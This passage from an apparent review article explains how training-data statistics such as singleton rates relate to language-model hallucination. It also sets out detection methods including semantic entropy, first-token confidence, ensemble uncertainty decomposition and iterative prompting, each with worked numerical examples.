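A bigram model can only produce pairs of adjacent items that occurred in training, so every false record recombines parts of true ones. Suppose the training data contain two dramas, one from 1994 and one from 2003, that share only their genre. The table shows how often the model gives a drama the wrong year.

| Copies of the 1994 film | Copies of the 2003 film | Singleton rate | Records with the wrong year |
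|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 50% |

The second row has a lower singleton rate and a lower error rate than the first. But the third row has no singletons and as many errors as the first, because the two years are again equally likely after "Drama". In this example, the errors depend on how evenly the copies are divided. Changing γ alters both the evenness and the singleton rate, so the film experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

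Miao and Kearns then tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, older models from Google and OpenAI, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography had seven attributes, such as a birth date, a college and an employer, and used one of several wordings. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons produced fewer false biographies when writing freely, and they learned faster. The correlation therefore also appears in a more realistic type of model, though the counts were varied in the same way as before.

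### Repeating a few examples

To change miscalibration without changing the singleton rate of the original data, Miao and Kearns gave some training examples extra weight. In the bigram models, they repeated a randomly chosen set of records by counting each pair of neighbouring items in them once more. Repeating 312 of 5,000 records, or about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases but greatly increased miscalibration. The reduction in hallucination was greatest when the singleton rate was high. When they repeated all the records, every count doubled, so the probabilities stayed the same and miscalibration returned to its original level.

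In the smaller T5 model, trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training reduced hallucination by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Errors on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" remained roughly level. Without the repetition, those errors continued to decline, so the repetition also prevented some of the accuracy gains that further training would have brought. In a comparison of several settings, hallucination fell by up to 38% and miscalibration rose by up to 17% on data with a singleton rate of about 27%.

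Timing had opposite effects in the two designs. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither design. Since most current assistants share GPT-2's decoder-only design, the 40% reduction is a poor guide to how the method would affect them. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

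These results fit the theorem, but many other results would fit it too. More miscalibration reduces the lower bound on hallucination, which allows hallucination to fall but doesn't require it to. The bound would still have held if repetition had raised hallucination in every model. Das and Srivastava's analysis suggests a more specific explanation, that repetition reduces hallucination when it moves probability from new statements to ones the model has already seen.

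Experiments can show whether a theorem's assumptions are realistic and whether actual error rates are close to its bound, but they cannot refute the theorem when its assumptions hold. In these tests, the singleton rate alone was not enough to predict the hallucination rate.

### More singletons, more discoveries

Films and biographies contain few clues about unseen facts, but scientific data contain more. Uzunoglu and colleagues used scientific data to test whether singletons also lead to new true statements. They built fine-tuning sets from real scientific databases, with singleton rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, rather than estimating the singleton rate of an existing pretraining corpus.

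In the main task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some required properties and a description of a crystal's geometry, and had to name the material. The training materials came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project database. The test materials first appeared in a snapshot from September 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A second task asked for a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce specified changes in gene regulation. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it.

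Discoveries became more common as the singleton rate rose, in both tasks and both models. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials after training without singletons and 27.8% after training on singletons alone. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact material in the database, so an equally suitable alternative would have been scored as a hallucination.

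The effect on hallucination depended on the test set. On held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations both rose with the singleton rate, as the missing-mass account predicts. On the later materials, 98–99% of the output was new at every singleton rate, and a higher rate brought more discoveries and fewer hallucinations. The theorem assumes that the training data come from the same source as the materials used to judge the output, but the later materials contained a noticeably different mix of elements. The singleton rate therefore may not predict even whether hallucination rises or falls when the questions differ from the training data.

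Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether singletons mattered only because they made the training data more varied. They built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements. At a singleton rate of 0, every combination appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate.

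In this control, data with more singletons had less evenly distributed counts, the reverse of the film experiment, so evenness alone is less likely to explain the effect on discoveries. The control did not measure hallucination, so it does not show what caused the errors in the film data.

### How knowledge and false answers develop together

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a 44-million-parameter model as it learned synthetic biographies. They tested it with sentence templates it had not seen for the person in question, so that they would not mistake memorised wording for knowledge.

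The model learned in three phases. Its performance first improved, then plateaued, and only then did it learn facts about individuals. During the plateau, the model developed circuits for recalling facts, built from attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. The plateau was longer when there were more people to learn about and shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

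Models began to hallucinate about people absent from the training data at the same time as they gained knowledge of the people in it. This is plausibly because a model that learns to connect names with particular attributes does the same for names it has never seen. Repeating some facts may therefore help a model learn sooner, but repetition alone does not teach it to recognise when a name is unfamiliar.

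### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

How often a fact appeared in pretraining is only an indirect guide to whether a model knows it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested directly which facts Google's base model PaLM 2-S knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. This applied to 36% of the questions, including "Where is Benedict located?", whose answer is Hubbard County.

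The known facts fell into three groups. The greedy answer was always right for "highly known" facts and sometimes right for "maybe known" ones. For "weakly known" facts, the greedy answer was never right, but sampled answers sometimes were.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The table gives its test accuracy after training on one type of fact, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes through the data.

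| Test questions | Trained on unknown facts: best point / 50 passes | Trained on "maybe known" facts: best point / 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% / 25.8% | 43.6% / 43.2% |
| Highly known | 95.6% / 55.8% | 98.4% / 97.5% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% / 36.6% | 69.9% / 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% / 12.2% | 12.1% / 12.9% |
| Unknown | 0.6% / 3.2% | 1.0% / 1.3% |

Long training on unknown facts thus made the model less accurate on questions it had previously answered reliably. In mixed training sets, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at the best point, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes, removing them helped considerably.

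A simple linear formula described the results well. Test accuracy was 0.83 percentage points lower for every 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and 0.73 points higher for every 10% that consisted of known facts it had learned. The harm extended to other types of question but was smaller. For example, learning new locations could lead to errors about who founded an organisation.

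Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. Interference between facts could also contribute. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that once a model has learned a new answer, the tokens of that answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned about Hubbard County might then give it as the answer to questions about other places. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a small model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people it had learned about earlier.

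If a habit of answering causes some of the errors, changing the answers a model is trained on should reduce them. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%.

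These experiments used a single model and short answers. They give a reason, separate from the Kalai–Vempala bound, why unfamiliar facts in the training data can increase errors. They do not test the bound itself, because the scores fell on facts that the model had learned in pretraining.

### What counts as "once"

Checking the theorem on a large assistant would require the singleton rate of its pretraining corpus, which none of these experiments measured. One obstacle to measuring it is paraphrase. If a corpus states ten facts in ten different wordings each, a program that compares sentences would count 100 singletons, a rate of 100%, even though every fact appears ten times and the rate by meaning is 0.

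Searching for pairs of names, as Kandpal and colleagues did, handles differences in wording but is imprecise. They read a sample of 300 documents that their program had marked as relevant. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If that 33% applied to every document independently, the chance that no document contained the answer would be 67% for a fact with one marked document and about 2% for a fact with ten. The method is therefore least reliable for facts that appear only once, which are the ones the singleton rate counts.

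Counting explicit statements of a fact can also understate its support in the corpus, because some texts only imply the fact. For example, a text saying that a singer turned 40 on 3 May 2022 implies that she was born on 3 May 1982. If one other text states her date of birth directly, the count is one, although two texts support the fact.

Uzunoglu and colleagues counted related facts in groups. In the materials task, a singleton is a combination of elements that appears once, so water and hydrogen peroxide count as two appearances of the combination of hydrogen and oxygen. A training set with a singleton rate of 0 may therefore consist entirely of materials that each appear once. In the DNA task, a sequence is a singleton if no other training sequence overlaps more than 150 of its 200 bases. These definitions suit the study of discovery, but the resulting rates are not the singleton rates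 in the original theorem.

Even a perfect count of the facts in the training data would not show which ones a model retained. Suppose 20% of a source's text states facts missing from the training data, and another 15% states facts that were in the data but that the model did not retain. If the model cannot distinguish either kind from falsehoods, it may hallucinate at a rate near 35%, although the singleton rate is only about 20%.

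Repeated training has the opposite effect on memory. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b for three or five passes instead of one, the model saw every singleton several times, although the data's singleton rate stayed the same. Discoveries no longer increased with the singleton rate, and the model's confidence became less accurate, most of all in the sets with the most singletons.

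## Measuring disagreement in meaning: semantic entropy

Singleton rates describe a whole training set, so they cannot show which of a model's answers are wrong. Identifying those answers requires a score for each question. One candidate is the entropy of the answers the model might give, but this entropy rises when answers differ only in wording, as well as when they differ in meaning.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead, called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and tested it on assistants.

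### From samples to meanings

The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with randomly sampled tokens. A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups.

The grouping relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the second statement doesn't specify the city, so the two answers go in different groups. The test also takes the question into account. "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

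A separate language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a network with 1.5 billion parameters trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with human raters'. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

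Suppose ten samples answer the question about France's capital as follows.

| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 2 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 1 | Lyon |

The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28 nats. The two meanings have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33 nats. If the four wordings had named four different cities, the semantic entropy would also have been 1.28 nats.

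This calculation uses only counts. Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy and used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. Their standard version corrects each answer's probability for length by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then adds up the corrected probabilities in each group. These sums can exceed 1, so each is divided by their total. For example, if three wordings of "Paris" have corrected probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and "Lyon" has 0.6, the sums are 2.4 and 0.6. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. The discrete and standard versions performed about equally well.

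The 2023 formula instead averaged the negative logarithms of the group probabilities, giving every group the same weight. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 rather than 0.33. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though both are called semantic entropy.

### How well the score finds errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The TriviaQA questions were given without supporting text, while the CoQA questions came with a passage that contained the answer. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters.

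| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of entropy over wordings, corrected for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of different meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average number of meanings when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Grouping by meaning improved on ordinary entropy by only 0.02 or 0.03. The advantage grew with model size and the number of samples.

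The gain was larger in the 2024 study, where the models answered in full sentences and could vary their wording more. Farquhar and colleagues tested six assistants from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, Wikipedia passages, the life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. For each question, GPT-4 checked one answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, against the reference answer. The researchers computed the entropy from ten other answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

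Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, averaged 0.698, even with solved examples in the prompt. A classifier trained to predict from the model's internal values whether its answer would be right averaged 0.687. The averages for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

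Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate a model becomes if it declines to answer the questions with the highest scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gets 17 of the 20 questions with the highest entropy wrong. If it declines those 20, it answers 57 of the remaining 80 correctly, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 71%. Semantic entropy did better than the other methods on this measure too.

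Longer texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the program computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average over the six questions. These scores identified false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, though P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims. The main source of error was that some questions did not address the claim's main point.

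### Confabulations and repeated errors

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only some hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes correctly answer "KRAS G12C" and sometimes incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D". The category excludes misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods a model generates because training rewarded them.

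The score cannot detect errors outside the category. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, they form one group and the discrete semantic entropy is 0. No right answer can score lower, so these errors can at best tie with right answers, and the AUROC for telling the two apart cannot exceed 0.5. This can happen even if the model is not completely certain of the wrong answer. If it gives a wrong meaning a probability of 0.98, all ten samples will share that meaning 82% of the time.

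Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They classed an error as self-consistent if 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. (Values slightly above 0.5 are possible when the score uses probabilities or new samples, since it need not then be exactly 0.)

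The overall AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so it depends on what share of them vary across samples and what share repeat. If 70% of a model's errors vary and have an AUROC of 0.90, and the other 30% repeat and have an AUROC of 0.45, the overall value is 0.77. If 60% repeat and the AUROC for each type stays the same, the overall value is 0.63. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore detect a smaller share of the errors that better models make.

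The 2024 study counted every wrong answer as an error without labeling confabulations separately, so its AUROC probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a major type of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect other types too. This argument is weak, since the classifier was simple and trained on only 400 questions per collection. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a small network trained on the model's internal values outperformed semantic entropy on repeated errors in all eight comparisons and on varying errors in six.

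A high score can mislead too, because a question with several right answers also produces samples with different meanings. Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, but a user wants to know about the one answer they received. In the Paris example, the score is 0.33 whether that answer was "Paris" or "Lyon".

A sampling-agreement score avoids this last problem by measuring the share of samples that match the answer given, here 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Lyon". However, the score does not depend on how the other samples are distributed. If five of ten samples match the answer, the agreement is 0.5 whether the other five agree with each other or all differ, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second.

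### Mistakes in the grouping

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgements against 300 hand-labelled examples from each collection and found it about 93% accurate on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. Its mistakes can change the entropy considerably. If it fails to match the three samples of "It's Paris" with the rest, the groups have 6, 3 and 1 members, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.90. If it wrongly groups "Lyon" with "Paris", the entropy falls to 0.

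Sometimes it is unclear whether two answers should count as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program separated them and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. If the samples split four to six, the entropy would be 0.67, twice that of the Paris example, where one sample was wrong.

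The grouping can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a second group. If B comes first, all three form one group. Kuhn and colleagues noticed this but found it rarely mattered.

Grouping becomes much less reliable when the answers are incoherent. At a temperature of 1.5, many of OPT's answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the grouping fell to 61%. Ordinary entropy, corrected for length, then did better than semantic entropy. A very low temperature is also a problem, because the samples hardly differ. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, but Farquhar and colleagues, who used 1, did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings.

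Studies also differ in their entailment model and matching rule, so published results for semantic entropy do not all describe exactly the same method. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues returned to DeBERTa and relaxed the rule, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses RoBERTa because the usual model did not run on its software.

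### How many samples are enough?

A meaning with a probability of 0.1 is absent from all ten samples 35% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that discrete semantic entropy from small samples was lower on average than a reference value from 100 samples.

Their correction builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala apply to training data. Here a singleton is a meaning that appears in only one sample. The Paris example has one singleton in ten samples, so the estimated probability that another sample would have a new meaning is 0.1. The Chao–Shen estimator, a formula from ecology, uses this probability to shrink the observed shares from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.81 and 0.09. It then gives extra weight to rare meanings to make up for other rare meanings that the samples missed. This raises the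 estimated entropy from 0.33 to 0.53.

McCabe and colleagues modified this estimator by adding a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail each other. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 with plain counts to 0.56 with Chao–Shen and 0.45 with the modified version. *SENECA* (2026) offers another correction for small samples. Neither correction fixes errors in how the answers are grouped, and splitting one meaning into several groups can bias the result in the opposite direction from a small sample.

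Kuhn and colleagues found that using more than ten samples did not significantly improve the detection of errors. This is compatible with the bias, because AUROC stays the same if all values are too low by a similar amount. A rule with a fixed threshold, such as declining every question with an entropy above 0.5, is more sensitive to the bias.

Entropy may not be necessary for finding wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues tested five models on four collections, and two estimates of the number of meanings ranked above every version of semantic entropy. A raw count of meanings had earlier done worse than semantic entropy with OPT, but these estimates also account for unseen meanings or degrees of similarity.

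Generating the extra answers takes most of the computation. Checking every pair among ten answers would take 45 comparisons, each in two directions, but checking each new answer against only the first member of each group takes far fewer. In the Paris example, nine are enough if "Lyon" comes last. Judging a pair with DeBERTa is also faster than generating a single token with a large model.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that measuring semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as producing an ordinary answer, so they train a small predictor to estimate it from the model's internal values for a single answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still samples answers, but decides how many to draw for each question by stopping when the estimate is precise enough.

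### Confidence from the first token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked whether short factual questions need repeated sampling at all. Their score uses one greedy answer. It finds the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". It then takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes their entropy H. First-token confidence is

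φ = 1 − H / ln 100.

φ is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. With "Paris" at 0.9 and "Lyon" at 0.1, H is 0.33 and φ is 0.93. If four tokens each have probability 0.25, φ is 0.70.

Gabriel and Wang tested three assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared φ with several sampling-agreement scores, each based on ten samples, and with the confidence the model stated as a number from 0 to 100. They did not test semantic entropy itself. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

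| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a short reply | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence (φ) had a higher AUROC than agreement in meaning in all six combinations of model and collection, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe the two measures as matching. In one combination, stated confidence scored 0.002 higher than φ. Adding agreement in meaning to φ raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average, so the first token already contained most of the useful information in the ten samples.

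The chain rule explains how this is possible. The entropy of a complete answer equals the entropy of its first token plus the average entropy of the rest. The models were instructed to answer in as few words as possible, so the first token usually began a name. Once a model has written the start of "Shakespeare" rather than "Marlowe", the remaining tokens are almost certain, so nearly all the entropy is in the first. The short format also removes most differences in wording, which is probably why grouping by meaning hardly improved on matching exact strings.

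Sampling adds noise to the same information. If the greedy answer has a probability of 0.7, between five and nine of ten samples will match it about 92% of the time. The first-token distribution gives the probabilities at that position exactly, without sampling.

By the same reasoning, φ should fail when the model is sure of the first token but not of the answer. For example, a model may be sure that an event took place in the 1900s but not in which year. If it writes "19" as the first token of the year, φ is close to 1 and the doubt appears only in the next token. When answers are full sentences, differences in wording again affect the score. If "Paris", "It", "The" and "Lyon" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as first tokens, φ is only 0.72, although 90% of the answers may mean Paris. Unlike discrete semantic entropy, φ also requires access to token probabilities.

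Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short English answers from small open models, and they do not expect φ to detect falsehoods that a model assigns a high probability. They also did not compare φ with the sequence probability, which takes just as little compute. Their results show that a single token can replace ten samples when answers are very short, but not how φ compares with semantic entropy on the sentence-length answers of the 2024 study.

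## Ignorance or ambiguity? Two reasons for spread-out probabilities

Semantic entropy and first-token confidence both treat spread-out probabilities as a sign of likely error. But a question can have several right answers. Suppose someone asks a model to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, and it gives "Elsa" and "Anna" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.69 nats, and both answers are right. If the model splits its probability evenly between two possible birthplaces of one person, the entropy is the same, but at least half of its answers are wrong.

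Statisticians call the spread in the *Frozen* case aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the question itself. The spread in the birthplace case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. To separate the two, researchers have compared several models, altered the prompt, and had a model generate more examples.

### Splitting entropy with an ensemble

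An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. Averaging the members' probabilities for each token gives the ensemble's prediction, and the entropy of this average is the total uncertainty.

Now suppose we pick one member at random and draw a token from its distribution. Before we know which member we picked, the entropy of the token is the total. Once we know, the entropy that remains is, on average, the mean of the members' own entropies. This remainder cannot come from disagreement between the members, so it counts as aleatoric. The difference is the epistemic part:

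epistemic part = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction).

In information theory, this difference is called the mutual information between the member and the token. It measures how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other, and it is never negative. The table gives each member's probabilities for two tokens.

| Ensemble | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
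|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member certain of a different token | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both members split evenly | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One member fairly sure, one not | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The first two ensembles make the same average prediction, so the difference shows only in the individual members' predictions. The method also depends on members making different mistakes. If all of them have learned the same myth, they make the same prediction and the epistemic part is 0.

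### An early test on captions and tables

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) measured how both parts relate to hallucination. Xiao and Wang studied networks that describe a photograph or a table, and counted anything the input did not support as hallucination. They point out that a token's entropy includes contributions from both suitable and unsuitable tokens. For a photograph of a sofa, a network could split its probability between "sofa" and "couch" without any risk of hallucinating.

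Xiao and Wang trained four types of captioning network on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with captions. In all four, objects named at higher entropy were more often absent from the photograph. They also checked the verbs by hand in 400 captions per network. At entropies of up to 0.8, three networks produced no unsuitable verbs, and 3% of the fourth network's verbs were unsuitable. Above 4.0, between 22% and 44% of the verbs were unsuitable.

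The epistemic part's correlation with hallucination was 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for the aleatoric part. The epistemic correlation was higher in every network, but in one the two were close, at 0.313 and 0.299. Even a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variance.

The second task was to write a sentence about highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. Human raters judged 99% of the sentences with the lowest average uncertainty to be faithful to the table, compared with 79% of those in the middle and 41% of those with the highest. This comparison used total uncertainty. Only 46% of the most uncertain sentences were fluent, so the score may have been detecting bad writing in general.

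Xiao and Wang then tried to prevent hallucinations by changing beam search, a decoding rule that keeps several partial sentences, extends each by one token and retains those with the highest log-probabilities. They subtracted λ times each candidate's uncertainty from its log-probability. For example, a candidate with a log-probability of −2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.05 normally ranks above one with −2.3 and 0.01. With λ = 10, their scores become −2.5 and −2.4, so the second ranks first. The table shows the results for one captioning network, with a five-member ensemble and the heaviest penalties.

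| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic part, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric part, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

By these figures, the epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and 670 correct ones, or about four correct objects for each hallucinated one. The aleatoric penalty removed about twelve correct objects for each hallucinated one, partly because it favoured captions such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Xiao and Wang suggest that penalising aleatoric uncertainty pushes a network towards low entropy everywhere, even where several words would be suitable.

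On the tables, an epistemic penalty with λ = 10 raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but fluency fell from 92% to 83%. At λ = 20, faithfulness fell back to 80% and fluency to 73%. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so the gain of five percentage points could be due to chance.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small and each did a single task, so training five copies was affordable. Training several copies of a large language model costs so much that researchers usually vary only the fine-tuning. Later methods therefore try to separate ignorance from ambiguity with a single model.

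### Putting an answer into the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, iterative prompting. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method is based on the idea that a model that has learned the answer is less likely to change it when the prompt contains a wrong one. A program adds a candidate answer to the prompt, with a sentence such as "A possible answer to the question is Lyon", and repeats the question. If the candidate's probability rises sharply, the model probably had not learned the answer.

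The method measures this effect as mutual information. If two well-informed people independently answer a question that has several right answers, they may choose different ones, but the first person's choice does not affect the second's. Similarly, a model that matched the true distribution of answers would assign the same probabilities whatever candidate the prompt contained. Any dependence between the candidate and the model's answer is therefore the model's error and cannot come from ambiguity.

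Both models in the table give A and B a probability of 0.5 each when the prompt contains only the question.

| Model | Probability of A with A in the prompt | Probability of A with B in the prompt | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the candidate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows the candidate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

For the second model, the entropy of the new answer is 0.69 nats on its own and 0.33 nats once we know the candidate. The difference, 0.37 nats when computed from unrounded values, is the mutual information between the two answers. It is also a lower bound on the model's error, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p is the model's distribution over pairs of answers and q is the true one, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all pairs. In the true distribution, the two answers are independent.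 Of all distributions with this property, the closest to the model's keeps its probabilities for each answer and drops the dependence between them, and the model's divergence from that distribution equals the mutual information. The model's distribution is therefore at least 0.37 nats from the true one.

The bound works in only one direction, because a model that gives the same false answer whatever the prompt contains has a mutual information of 0. The argument also assumes that a candidate answer in the prompt would not affect the output of a model that had learned the correct answer. But stated answers in ordinary text are often correct, so a model may have learned to favor them even when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic for this reason, and cite studies of what models do when a prompt conflicts with what they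 have learned.

### Imagining more examples

A prompt can also contain worked examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to complete, which is called in-context learning. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the examples make some possible tasks more probable than others. One prompt in the paper labels four news items as sports, science, world or business, and then gives an item about British canoeists. Llama-2-7B gave a wrong label in six of 24 attempts. Its wrong labels included "Olympics", which fits the topic but is not a label in this task.

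Jesson and colleagues therefore define hallucination relative to the task. They take a set of responses with a total probability of at least 1 − ε under the true task, where ε is small, and call any response outside that set a hallucination. Since the true task is unknown, they average the hallucination rate over the possible tasks, weighting each by its probability given the examples, and call the result the posterior hallucination rate.

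Suppose the examples leave two tasks equally probable. One labels the new case "Sports" with probability 0.99, and the other labels it "Business" with probability 0.99. The model therefore gives each label a probability of 0.5. With ε = 0.05, each task makes only its own likely label acceptable, so the posterior hallucination rate is 0.5. If the examples instead point to a single task that assigns each label with probability 0.5, the model makes the same prediction, but both labels are acceptable and the rate is 0.

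A language model does not list the possible tasks, so the method gets at them indirectly. Doob's theorem, a result in probability theory, implies that an endless supply of examples would generally reveal the task. The program therefore has the model continue the prompt with invented examples, and treats the extended prompt as one possible task. It then

1. samples responses to the new case with the extended prompt, and finds the log-probability below which a share ε of them falls;
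2. samples responses with the original prompt, and counts how many have a log-probability below this cutoff when the extended prompt is used;
3. repeats both steps with other extensions and averages the results.

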